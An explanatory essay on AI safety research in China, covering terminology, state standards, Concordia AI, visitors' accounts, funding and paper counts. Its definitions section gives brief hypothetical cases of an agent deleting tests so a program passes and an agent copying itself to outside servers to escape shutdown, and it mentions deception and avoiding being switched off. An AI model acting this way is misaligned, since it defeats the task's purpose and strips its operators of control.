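# AI Safety Research in China: How Mature It Is and How Western Safety Ideas Have Been Received

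## Background: what counts as AI safety in China, and what is in dispute

Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories, companies and a few nonprofits do research on AI safety, which aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some of the field's central ideas come from Britain and the United States, where a few researchers began writing about the dangers of very capable machines more than twenty years ago. In China, "AI safety" also refers to the state's effort to control what chatbots may say. Partly for that reason, foreign observers can read the same Chinese documents and reach opposite conclusions about how seriously China takes the risks of advanced AI.

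### Frontier safety, alignment, loss of control and content security

Frontier AI safety concerns severe risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. For example, a developer may check before releasing a model whether it could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) sorts systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do. It covers large general models and narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as a model for bioengineering. It excludes the game-playing program AlphaGo, which is narrow and low-risk. It also excludes autonomous weapons, because its scope is limited to non-military dangers.

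Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to get a program through its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent has met the letter of the instruction and defeated its purpose, which is a small failure of alignment. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a system: an agent copies itself to outside servers, say, and keeps running there after its operators shut down the original. (Chinese officials use the phrase too, in a sense that scholars dispute.)

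Content security aims instead to keep the outputs of AI systems within the state's rules on permitted speech. For China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Alex Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek produced stock statements about the government's care for traditional cultures and named no programme. Alibaba's model named some and added praise for official efforts. One question to three models is only an illustration, but it shows the difference. The first two answers would satisfy a censor, but they do not indicate whether either model would help someone build a weapon.

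### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that it appears in the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". The word carries political weight because Xi Jinping often speaks of balancing development with *anquan*.

English roughly distinguishes safety from security, while the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), uses a simple version of the distinction, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that misreads the road because its sensors have limits poses a safety problem. An attacker who installs a tampered software update in the car poses a security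 problem, which may then cause a crash. Zhao warns that if review documents call both of these *anquan* problems, reviewers may check the list of hazards thoroughly and never ask who might attack the update system.

Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to use another word, *anbao* (安保), for security. The proposal covers only new papers, textbooks and engineering documents, because laws, standards and university courses have already fixed the old usage, which Zhao concedes is the strongest objection. Zhao, a Chinese scholar, made this case to Chinese colleagues in May 2026, which suggests that the terminology causes problems within Chinese as well as in translation. Zhao's glossary has no entry for content security, which doesn't fit very well under either safety or security, since a forbidden remark about Taiwan involves no accident or intrusion.

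English speakers also differ on where safety ends and security begins. Zhou, Ng and Tse count misuse, such as using a model to develop a biological weapon, as a safety issue. Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, put "deliberate abuse" under security. The British government moved towards the translators' usage in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more prominence to crime and national security. Chinese customarily uses the same word for "safety" and "security" in the two names.

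In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document for companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public. The document has its own English title, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", but English readers know it by the title in CSET's translation, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Readers who see "security" in the title will expect rules against hacking, while those who see "safety" will expect something closer to a Western policy on dangerous AI.

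Both would find a little of what they expected. There are provisions on hacking: providers must watch for malicious inputs and audit their code for vulnerabilities. There is one sentence on runaway systems and weapons, which tells providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to attend to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. Most of the testing apparatus, though, concerns content. An appendix lists 31 risks, and the group at the head of the list is content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the image of the state. Discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of personal rights follow. A provider should write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. From a separate bank of questions that the model ought to refuse, the provider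 draws at least 300, and the model must refuse 95% of them. (It must also answer at least 95% of a second sample, which includes innocuous questions about China's history and political system, so blanket refusal is no way out.)

None of the 31 risks is deception, self-copying or help with a weapon. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, noted that the document had no concrete testing requirements for these dangers. This official Chinese AI safety document does warn of self-replicating AI, but a reader who learned only that would be badly misled about what companies had to do. When reading such documents, it helps to check what they require someone to measure rather than rely on the word "safety" in the title.

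Translators differ on whether to write "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of an earlier think-tank white paper uses "Artificial Intelligence Security" in the title. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both words, separated by a slash, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Zhou, Ng and Tse do the same where the meaning is unclear. The slash is awkward but probably the most faithful translation.

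### Where the Western field came from

The Western field began at the margins of academic computer science. In the 2000s, writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky in California and the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford argued that machines more capable than people might be very hard to control. Effective altruism, a movement that formed in Britain and the United States around 2011 to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, took up the problem. Its members thought the stakes were enormous and hardly anyone was working on it. Its career advisers steered graduates towards AI safety, and philanthropists close to the movement, above all the foundation Open Philanthropy, funded many of the small nonprofits that did the early work. Governments and large companies got involved later.

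This history affects how the ideas are received abroad. People anywhere can judge an argument about alignment on its technical merits, but it has often come with foreign grants, a foreign movement's vocabulary and the assumption that a private charity may set a research agenda. In China most research posts and money come through universities, state-backed laboratories and companies, and the authorities supervise foreign nonprofits closely. A Chinese scientist may therefore accept the argument but not want to be associated with the movement that introduced it.

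### The main Chinese bodies

Most of the organisations that matter to AI safety in China belong to the state or depend on it. Unless otherwise noted, the descriptions here follow *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an autumn 2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American safety institutes.

- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution that builds AI systems and publishes widely used tests of them, some of which cover help with weapons and cyberattacks.
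- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also government-backed, develops large models and brings Chinese and foreign scientists together to discuss extreme risks.
- Tsinghua University in Beijing has technical groups that work on safety and a policy institute, the Institute for AI International Governance, whose head, Xue Lan, has spoken repeatedly about extreme risks.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also tests commercial models, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes its latest call for companies to take part.
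- TC260, the committee behind the 2024 document, writes China's cybersecurity standards, including those for AI.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads most of the binding rules on AI, which according to Ng had concentrated up to 2024 on social stability and data security.

These bodies overlap a good deal. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu AI all helped draft TC260's document. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), as do BAAI and CAICT. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls CnAISDA China's "self-described counterpart" to foreign AI safety institutes. The same researcher may therefore work on both a paper about deceptive models and a standard about forbidden speech.

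Concordia AI (安远AI) is the exception. It is a social enterprise in Beijing that studies and promotes frontier AI safety and brings people together to discuss it. It says that no government or political group funds it. Much of what English-language readers know about the subject comes from its staff. Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote their survey there. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports on policy and research every few weeks, and it also runs a platform that rates the risks of AI models.

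Concordia's staff are also participants. Its founder, Brian Tse, is an affiliate of GovAI, a research organisation that came out of Oxford, and wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse* profile. Kwan Yee Ng manages Concordia's engagement with the United Nations, the global AI summits and unofficial diplomatic dialogues, and publishes research on AI safety in China, according to Oxford Martin AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng* profile. Ng is also listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Concordia ran what it calls China's first fellowship in AI safety and alignment, and held its own safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Tse's *Time* article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, argues against Americans who treat China's supposed indifference to AI safety as a reason to race.

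Concordia exists to make the field grow, so it has some reason to report that the field is growing. Zhou, Ng and Tse disclosed that Concordia had taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said that none of this work was connected to their survey. I would not reject the evidence on these grounds, because Concordia also publishes unfavourable findings. The 2024 survey reported that Chinese industry associations cared mainly about content and data security, and in May 2026 Concordia said that safeguards against loss of control were stagnating. But a favourable finding that nobody outside Concordia has checked deserves less confidence than one with a second source.

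### Three disputed questions

Chinese researchers have published many papers on the risks of advanced AI, and many have signed statements about them. People disagree about whether this amounts to a field with its own problems and its own researchers, or a side interest of scientists who mainly work on other things.

The disagreement is sharper over how Chinese researchers and officials have received ideas that began in the West. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, see Chinese thinking moving towards international concerns about catastrophic risk. Singer points to the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. China Media Project replies that ten of the 17 also had input into the state's content standards for generative AI, and concludes that the companies' promise of "safety" probably meant political security first. These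 commitments and standards are evidence of what companies will sign and what the regulator checks, respectively. The tests that companies choose to run could support either view.

People disagree about whether bringing Western safety work and effective altruism into China helps or backfires. Supporters hope to find allies in the only other country with AI developers of comparable importance, while sceptics fear that foreign sponsorship will discredit AI safety there.

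### What "mature" could mean

The first of these disputes often remains unresolved because the parties apply different tests. It helps to distinguish five, since a field may pass one and fail another.

The number of people working on AI safety in China is hard to pin down. Concordia listed 13 key research groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, while its monthly count of frontier safety papers more than doubled. The list shrank because Concordia had tightened its criteria to require a senior author with at least three such papers. A head count is also of little use unless it separates people who work mainly on safety from those who write one paper and move on.

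Quality and originality are harder to judge. Zhou, Ng and Tse found that 8 of the 11 groups had at least one senior author who had received best-paper honours at a leading conference or ranked among the most cited scientists in their field. They acknowledge that these measures are incomplete and lag behind events. The measures also reflect earlier work on any subject, so they show that able researchers have taken an interest in safety, but not whether their safety papers are good. It would be evidence of originality if laboratories elsewhere took up a problem or method that a Chinese group had proposed.

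For safety research to last in China, students there must be able to write a doctorate on frontier safety, find a job in the field and win domestic grants, without relying on a foreign donor or on one sympathetic professor.

A signed pledge is weak evidence that AI safety ideas have affected a company. There is stronger evidence if the developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and stronger still if it has delayed or changed a model because of what it found.

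Effects on policy also vary in strength. The weakest is a mention, like TC260's sentence on self-replicating AI. A binding requirement is much stronger, and China already has a process that could be used to impose one. Developers of public AI services must assess their own systems and submit the results to the regulator. As Ng observed, officials who became worried about biological weapons could simply add them to that assessment.

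## First-hand accounts of the community, 2023 to 2026

Foreigners have often relon accounts from residents and visitors to learn whether China had an AI safety community. In spring 2023 a Chinese writer looked for one and found almost nobody. In July 2026 several foreign visitors found institutes, crowded conference sessions and a new research hub at Tsinghua University. A good deal changed in those three years, but the accounts also differ because the witnesses looked in different places and counted different people.

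### Two sceptical posts from 2023

In April 2023, a new Chinese guideline on AI led some readers of LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early Western argument about AI risk took place, to hope that Beijing might join a treaty to restrain the technology. Lao Mein (2023), a Chinese user of the forum, thought this naive and, in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, called the guideline a public-relations statement that nobody in China was discussing. Lao Mein also described how little of a safety community there was.

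By this account, most members of the Chinese forums on effective altruism and AI safety were expatriates or people living outside China. They wrote mainly in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. The only significant safety organisation, Anyuan (Concordia AI's Chinese name), did only field-building, which means recruiting and connecting people to create a research field. Only one group did technical alignment research, and its founder paid for everything himself because he couldn't navigate the funding procedures of Western nonprofits. Chinese effective altruists weren't funding him either, and Lao Mein guessed that each side assumed the other would have made contact if money were needed. Field-building had gone on for more than five years, but Lao Mein concluded, "I see no field", and expected five more years on the same course to produce the same result.

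Lao Mein's "best guess" in a May post, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, was that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety in China, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists. Fewer than ten people worked on technical alignment.

Neither post explained how Lao Mein had arrived at these figures. One reader complained that the first post offered "~0 evidence", such as articles from Chinese newspapers, and asked for links because nobody could check its empirical claims. Another reader endorsed the whole post. A third, who had not lived in China since 2015, thought it unfair to accuse Chinese field-builders of merely hoping that a field would appear. This commenter had recently given an interview about AI safety to a Chinese magazine, *Sanlian Life Week*. It drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and, according to the commenter, only positive comments. A few people got in touch afterwards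 to ask about AI safety or effective altruism. A magazine interview doesn't create jobs, so Lao Mein and this commenter could both have been right.

Lao Mein also had a personal reason to describe the field as empty for lack of money. The second post proposed hiring researchers in China at generous salaries, so that they would tell their friends and the field would gain status. Lao Mein wanted to enter AI safety immediately, had one semester of graduate study, and planned to take some online courses before asking for funding.

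The larger problem is that Lao Mein was looking for people whose job was AI safety, and looking partly on English-language forums where a Chinese professor had little reason to post. In October 2023, six months after the first post, Concordia published a survey of about 160 pages, whose summary a member of the Effective Altruism Forum reproduced as *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. Concordia counted professors and students who published relevant papers, and it listed 13 key research groups, which can hardly have sprung up in six months. Lao Mein also discounted what professors wrote. He argued in the first post that Chinese scientists know which phrases help to get a paper published abroad, so a sentence about AI risk from Peking University need not mean that anyone there took it seriously.

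So the estimate of 10 to 20 may have been about right for jobs connected with the Western movement, but it is a poor guide to how many people in China were doing safety research. Concordia was the one organisation that Lao Mein had thought significant, though the second post judged its approach a failure so far. Its leaders, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, were naturally more positive. In May 2024 they gave a podcast interview, also called *The State of AI Safety in China*, and its introduction described the field as much more advanced than people generally appreciated.

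One of Lao Mein's observations holds up better than the numbers. Colleagues who heard about AI risk usually said it sounded interesting and that they would consider changing jobs if a company working on the problem paid well, and then they went back to their tasks. They didn't deny the risk or play it down.

### Nathan Labenz at Tsinghua

Nathan Labenz, the American host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and devoted the second part of *Nathan Goes to China* to the country's AI safety community. He flew first to Beijing, where he was invited to the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University's College of AI. The launch took place a couple of days before the World AI Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai. Labenz found a Chinese report of it but nothing in English.

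The event lasted a full day. The hub had a founding board of five, including a European professor who was taking a post at Tsinghua to help lead it. Several speakers said they wanted it to become like Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), where researchers come for a while, work alongside one another and exchange ideas. Someone also mentioned a similar hub in Singapore. The organisers had counted about 16 such hubs around the world, if Labenz remembered correctly, and wanted theirs to rank with the best. They planned to bring foreign researchers to Beijing for temporary stays and to pay for Tsinghua students to visit hubs abroad.

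Researchers then presented their work. Their slides showed the logos of Western organisations as sources of earlier research or as models to emulate. Labenz recalled seeing the logos of Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), METR (which measures how much models can do unaided), Palisade Research and the UK AI Security Institute. He thought Redwood Research's was there too.

This is the most useful part of his testimony, because he attended the launch and the speakers named public organisations in front of an audience. It is good evidence that a group at one of China's leading universities knows the Western field well and wants to belong to it. But a launch is mostly a statement of intentions, and the organisers had invited foreigners and arranged interpretation for them, so the speakers had some reason to mention organisations these guests would recognise. He does not say how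 many people the hub would employ, or for how long.

Labenz found very little in China that resembled the small American safety nonprofits. In the United States, he said, a person with a strange idea needs to persuade only one wealthy patron. A Chinese nonprofit needs official approval and cannot engage in political activism, and most of the organisations he could identify provided conventional social services. Universities therefore do most of the safety research, with companies contributing some. The researchers Labenz met had risen through doctorates and junior posts. They seemed less interested than American activists in remote scenarios, and more interested in reliability and in protecting children.

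He asked one professor, who had published a great deal on AI safety, whether colleagues shared their "p(doom)", or estimated probability that AI leads to catastrophe, over lunch. He also asked whether they read *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which AI development runs out of control amid rivalry with China. They did neither. The professor called the scenario too political and asked whether Americans really discussed p(doom) over lunch. A foreigner who looks for American habits could easily miss Chinese safety researchers, since a professor may work on deceptive models every day and still find it odd to estimate the probability of catastrophe. An observer who judged concern by lunchtime conversation would come away in 2026 with something like Lao Mein's view of 2023.

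Labenz's other encounters warrant more caution. He and several other visitors met senior staff of a large technology company, including its chief marketing officer, head of communications, general counsel and head of AI security. The staff said emphatically that they cared about catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. However, at least two of them were responsible for the company's image. They also said that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, surveyed American discussion of AI safety every day and sent them a report. This shows that someone at the company is paying attention, but such a report takes little effort to produce.

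Organisers also kept him out of some closed-door meetings between Chinese and foreign experts because the participants would be more comfortable without a podcaster. Someone told him that certain people in China regard AI safety as a Western plot to slow the country down, but he met nobody who expressed that view. Such sceptics would have had little reason to meet an American who had come to learn about AI safety, so their absence from his meetings is very weak evidence that they are rare.

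Labenz told listeners that he had paid for his own flights and hotels, had accepted about half a dozen meals from his hosts, and had no financial conflict of interest. But Anthropic sponsors the podcast, and an advertisement for its model Claude runs 15 minutes into the episode. The sponsorship has little bearing on what he saw at Tsinghua, but it matters more for the claim in the same episode that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest safeguards in the world.

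For the Chinese material, his earlier opinions are probably a greater source of bias. He acknowledged that he generally comes across as a "China dove", and he hoped the episode would dispel listeners' belief that China doesn't care about AI safety. Introducing his earlier interview with Brian Tse of Concordia, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he described the American and Chinese AI communities as similarly structured and pursuing much the same goals. He therefore went to China expecting to find roughly what he found. He also chose not to name anyone he met, so nobody else can ask the professor or the company the same questions.

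### What visitors to Shanghai heard about the companies

Other visitors to the July conference came away less encouraged about the companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects separate accounts written for the Asia Society, an American institution that promotes ties with Asia. The first two contributors differ considerably in tone.

Alvin Wang Graylin concluded that China's leading AI laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. The laboratories follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that safety in practice meant security and the control of information. He found that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, although it was getting more attention at some safety institutes.

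The conclusion about compliance is Graylin's own summary, and he doesn't say how many people in the laboratories would accept it. Several people he met argued that American restrictions on computing power make AI less safe because they leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing. That may be true, but one would also expect companies that want the restrictions lifted to say so. The request he heard most often was for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists.

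Paul Triolo, who had also attended in 2025, thought that China's safety community had made a lot of progress in a year. He saw Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua's policy institute, the standards bodies and the large developers appear together in workshops and discussions, along with people from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the scientist Zeng Yi leads. In his account, the groups were starting to divide the work, with Shanghai building the technical tools for testing models and the Beijing groups working out which risks to test for. He also found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to another developer's model before release, and pointed out that the laboratory develops models itself and might therefore have to judge its competitors.

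Much of the difference between the two accounts arises because Graylin was writing mainly about companies that sell models and Triolo about institutions that study them. A third contributor, Ran Guo, saw a similar split at several events in Beijing and Shanghai that month. High-level forums covered guardrails for AI agents, while industry sessions repeatedly returned to the supply of good data. Graylin and Triolo both want more cooperation between the United States and China. One reason to take Graylin's finding about the companies seriously is that it makes such cooperation harder to argue for.

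A named source, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, also supports this. He said in *China's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the Chinese technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, that the official tests take up a lot of employee hours and that the overwhelming majority of that time goes to political and social content.

Labenz, by contrast, had the impression that the companies had content more or less under control, and everywhere he went he heard people discussing agents and how to stop them doing damage. Both accounts may be true of the same firms, since an engineer who talks about agents at a conference may spend most of his working time checking a chatbot's answers about Taiwan. If so, Sheehan's account is a better guide to the work companies pay for, though the conference conversations show what worries their staff. Labenz also gathered that established companies such as Alibaba,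 Tencent and Ant Group were more inclined to do safety work than newer start-ups, which were mostly racing to catch up. He wasn't sure why, but suggested that the older firms had more to lose and could better afford it.

### Who employs safety researchers

There seems to be no reliable headcount for 2026 to compare with Lao Mein's guess. The field must have outgrown 10 or 20 people, since by Concordia's count Chinese groups published 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026 alone. But not all the people who wrote those papers are safety researchers by occupation. Many are presumably professors with several interests, or students who will move on to something else.

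Labenz says universities employ most of the researchers. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) also described research groups as concentrated in universities, but it is based on Concordia's figures, so it adds little independent support.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, published in autumn 2026 by a writer who had lived in Beijing, describes four state-backed bodies as the country's largest safety institutions: Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and the standards committee TC260. None of them exists mainly for safety, which has to compete for resources with the rest of their work. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated programme on safe and trustworthy AI and roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database, though it also develops the InternLM models. Its director,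 Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, a position of some influence in a body that offers few jobs. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, has also created few jobs, because its founders assembled it from people who already worked elsewhere and gave it no budget or staff of its own.

Companies also employ people under the heading of safety, but the label can be misleading. In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a new unit at the owner of TikTok, with the same rank as the departments behind its models and its main video app. Wang Yinglei, who had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, was to lead it. The department reportedly grew out of a data team, and TechNode describes its tasks as finding, generating, cleaning and grading data for ByteDance's models.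 Some of that work may serve safety, since what a model learns depends on its data, but a count of safety researchers that included the whole department would be very large and mostly meaningless.

A smaller commercial market has grown up around the rules. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who help companies through the registration the government requires before a public launch, and specialist firms that sell safety testing as a service. More than 6,000 companies appear on the approved list, so there is steady demand for help getting through the official process, which, as Sheehan observed, mostly concerns content.

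Concordia is one of the few places in China where people can work on frontier safety outside the state, a university or a technology company. Lao Mein's description of it as purely a field-building group no longer fits. Besides rating models, it has published a framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory for managing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Concordia staff also visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 to brief employees on international cooperation. Because of its partnership with Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia counts and classifies the papers of an institution it also works with.

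### Money and careers

Funding attracted more attention in autumn 2026. Concordia AI covered it in its 15 October newsletter, and on 20 October EconoTimes noted the lack of figures for money aimed specifically at safety research. ChinaTalk says more bluntly that independent AI safety in China has "basically no money".

The explanation begins with a 2016 Chinese law that requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants private donations for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, and is much less keen on organisations that choose their own causes. A second law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits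 had previously received 80 to 90% of their money from abroad. Within a few years they were getting the same share from Chinese sources. An American foundation therefore can't simply send a grant to a group in Beijing, as it could to one in London.

Domestic donors have not filled the gap. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total and 7% of the American one, while individuals gave 22% and 67%. Corporate donors are less likely than rich individuals to back an unpopular idea. The ChinaTalk writer estimates that Western philanthropists now spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety. There is no comparable Chinese figure, and the totals for all charity don't show how much goes to AI safety.

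The Tsinghua hub only partly fits this account. Its organisers told the audience that its money came from neither the government nor the university. Labenz supposed that it was philanthropic, but admitted that he hadn't entirely understood. According to ChinaTalk, around a tenth of Chinese donations in 2023 went to scientific research, an approved purpose. A hub inside a famous university could plausibly count as scientific research. If the hub was funded this way, a Chinese donor who would hesitate to support an independent safety group may be able to support similar research at a university. But the donor's identity, the amount and the length of the commitment would all matter, and none is clear.

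For young researchers, the lack of funding mostly means a lack of jobs. The ChinaTalk writer met plenty of talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, but they had no obvious way to do so apart from an underfunded doctoral track and a handful of positions. People around them expected them to get a "real" job in the end. The writer has followed AI safety since 2019 and would like China to have more independent organisations, so this account is not neutral, but it closely matches what Lao Mein heard three years earlier from colleagues, who said they would consider the work if somebody paid for it. Lao Mein and the ChinaTalk writer had different contacts, and neither found that the idea of AI risk put people off.

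A student in China can now write a doctorate on frontier safety, as many of the authors in Concordia's database are presumably doing. Finding a job afterwards is harder, especially for someone without the credentials state laboratories expect. Concordia has run a fellowship, and Tsinghua's planned stays and exchanges may help more students get started, but these are temporary and students will still need jobs afterwards.

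## Chinese safety papers: how many, and what they take from Western work

Few people in China have jobs in AI safety, but Chinese researchers publish a lot about it. Concordia AI counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, more than nine times the monthly average for mid-2023. Part of that growth comes from how Concordia defines a safety paper. The papers, especially the early ones, borrow heavily from Western work, though Western researchers have begun to use some Chinese methods and data.

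### How Concordia selects papers

Concordia's database includes a preprint or published paper if Chinese authors contributed substantially to it and the research concerns a frontier model, which in practice means a large general-purpose model or one built for scientific research. For example, it would exclude a Hangzhou group's paper showing that changing a few pixels can fool a small image classifier, even though the paper bears on safety. It would include the paper if the group showed that the same attack works on a chatbot that accepts images. *The State of AI Safety in China* acknowledges that the rule excludes many relevant papers, and explains that Concordia wanted a clearly defined set.

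Concordia then sorts the papers by topic. Alignment covers what AI systems are inclined to do, and robustness covers how well they resist attacks. Systemic safety covers wider dangers, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of scientific models. Monitoring covers tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to explain what happens inside a model. The scheme follows publications by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Sorting Chinese papers into American categories tends to make them look American, and Concordia could easily miss a Chinese line of research that fits none of the categories.

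"Chinese" is also a loose term. One of the 11 key groups in the 2024 edition worked at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. Another was ByteDance's Responsible AI team, but Concordia left ByteDance off its map of Chinese cities because the relevant researchers were based in the United States. Both groups belong in a study of Chinese researchers, but they are weak evidence that Chinese institutions support safety work.

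### From 6 papers a month to 57

| Period | Papers a month | Approximate doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | 5 months |
| June 2025 | about 36 | 13 months |
| April 2026 | 57 | 15 months |

The first two figures come from Concordia AI's 2024 edition. The last two come from EconoTimes, which took them from the edition that Concordia released on 14 July 2026 with a companion website. Nathan Labenz got a similar figure of 50 to 60 papers a month from the website, but he used the same database, so his figure is not independent evidence.

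The count grew 9.5-fold in the roughly 33 months between the first row and the last, doubling about every ten months on average. Growth was fastest early on, and since 2024 the count has taken more than a year to double. A single month is also an unreliable endpoint, because researchers rush to finish papers before conference deadlines. Labenz says in The Cognitive Revolution that the count grew more than tenfold, but he starts from "a couple" of papers a month, well below Concordia's average for 2023.

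Growth in AI research as a whole explains only a little of this. Stanford University's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications worldwide in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, an increase of roughly 9% a year. Even at three times that rate, the number of publications would not quite have doubled in 33 months.

The restriction to frontier models probably matters more. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old, and many robustness researchers still worked on smaller systems. They moved to large models along with the rest of the field, so some of them began to have papers in the database without changing their research questions. Counting papers on smaller models as well would show how much of the growth comes from this shift.

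Fashion may explain some of the rest. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an article on collaboration between institutions, summarises an index of AI research for the first quarter of 2026. According to the index, research in mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. The finding concerns all AI research, but if it also holds for safety, Chinese researchers might leave the subject as quickly as they took it up.

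Prestige may also be part of why some authors publish on safety. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the public statements of senior scientists, considers it plausible that some do so largely to place themselves in a global class of farsighted technical thinkers. Their results can still be sound, but authors who mainly want prestige are less likely to be working on safety in five years.

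The number of key groups has also risen, from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026, of which 20 are at universities. When Concordia set its threshold of three papers by one senior author, the whole database held about 130 papers. Chinese groups now publish several hundred a year, so that threshold is much easier to meet, and EconoTimes doesn't say whether Concordia still uses it. The longer list is therefore poor evidence that more groups specialise in safety.

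The best-known independent count of AI safety papers is too early to check Concordia's, because its data end just before Concordia's begin. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University mapped AI safety research from 2017 to 2022, using a broader definition than Concordia's. It found that safety made up about 2% of all AI research, with American authors well ahead of Chinese ones.

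Labenz asked AI chatbots how many safety papers English-speaking countries currently produce. Their answers ranged from 50 to a few hundred a month, so China could have already caught up or be several times behind. The range is little more than a guess, since the chatbots weren't applying Concordia's rule.

### Bostrom in a Chinese engineering journal

Chinese scientists had written about the dangers of very capable AI before Concordia began its count. In 2021 Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues published an article in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, with the English title *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Huang then headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Gao directed Peng Cheng Laboratory, a large state research institute in Shenzhen. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can match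 people at most kinds of mental work. "Security" here translates *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", and much of the article concerns machines that people might be unable to control.

The article draws on *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. Whatever the goal, acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would probably help the machine achieve it. Bostrom divided the possible remedies into limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals, and called the latter "motivation selection".

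Huang, Gao and colleagues traced the danger to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They proposed assessing an AGI by its abilities, motivations and behaviour. They recommended that during research, developers build models that people can interpret and verify, and strictly limit the system's basic values. When the system is deployed, developers should select its motivations and give it human values. They also called for international cooperation and for training specialists.

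The paper reports no experiments. It advises giving a machine human values but, like Bostrom's book, doesn't work out how to do so, which is the hard part. It matters mainly because it presented the argument to Chinese engineers in a journal they respect, under the names of two very senior scientists. Huang also endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, a book on alignment by the British computer scientist Stuart Russell.

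### The Peking University survey

Gao is also last author on *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji and colleagues, 2023), which a group at Peking University led. The 2021 article relied on a philosopher's argument, while the survey organises the technical literature published since then, most of it from American and British laboratories, for students and researchers.

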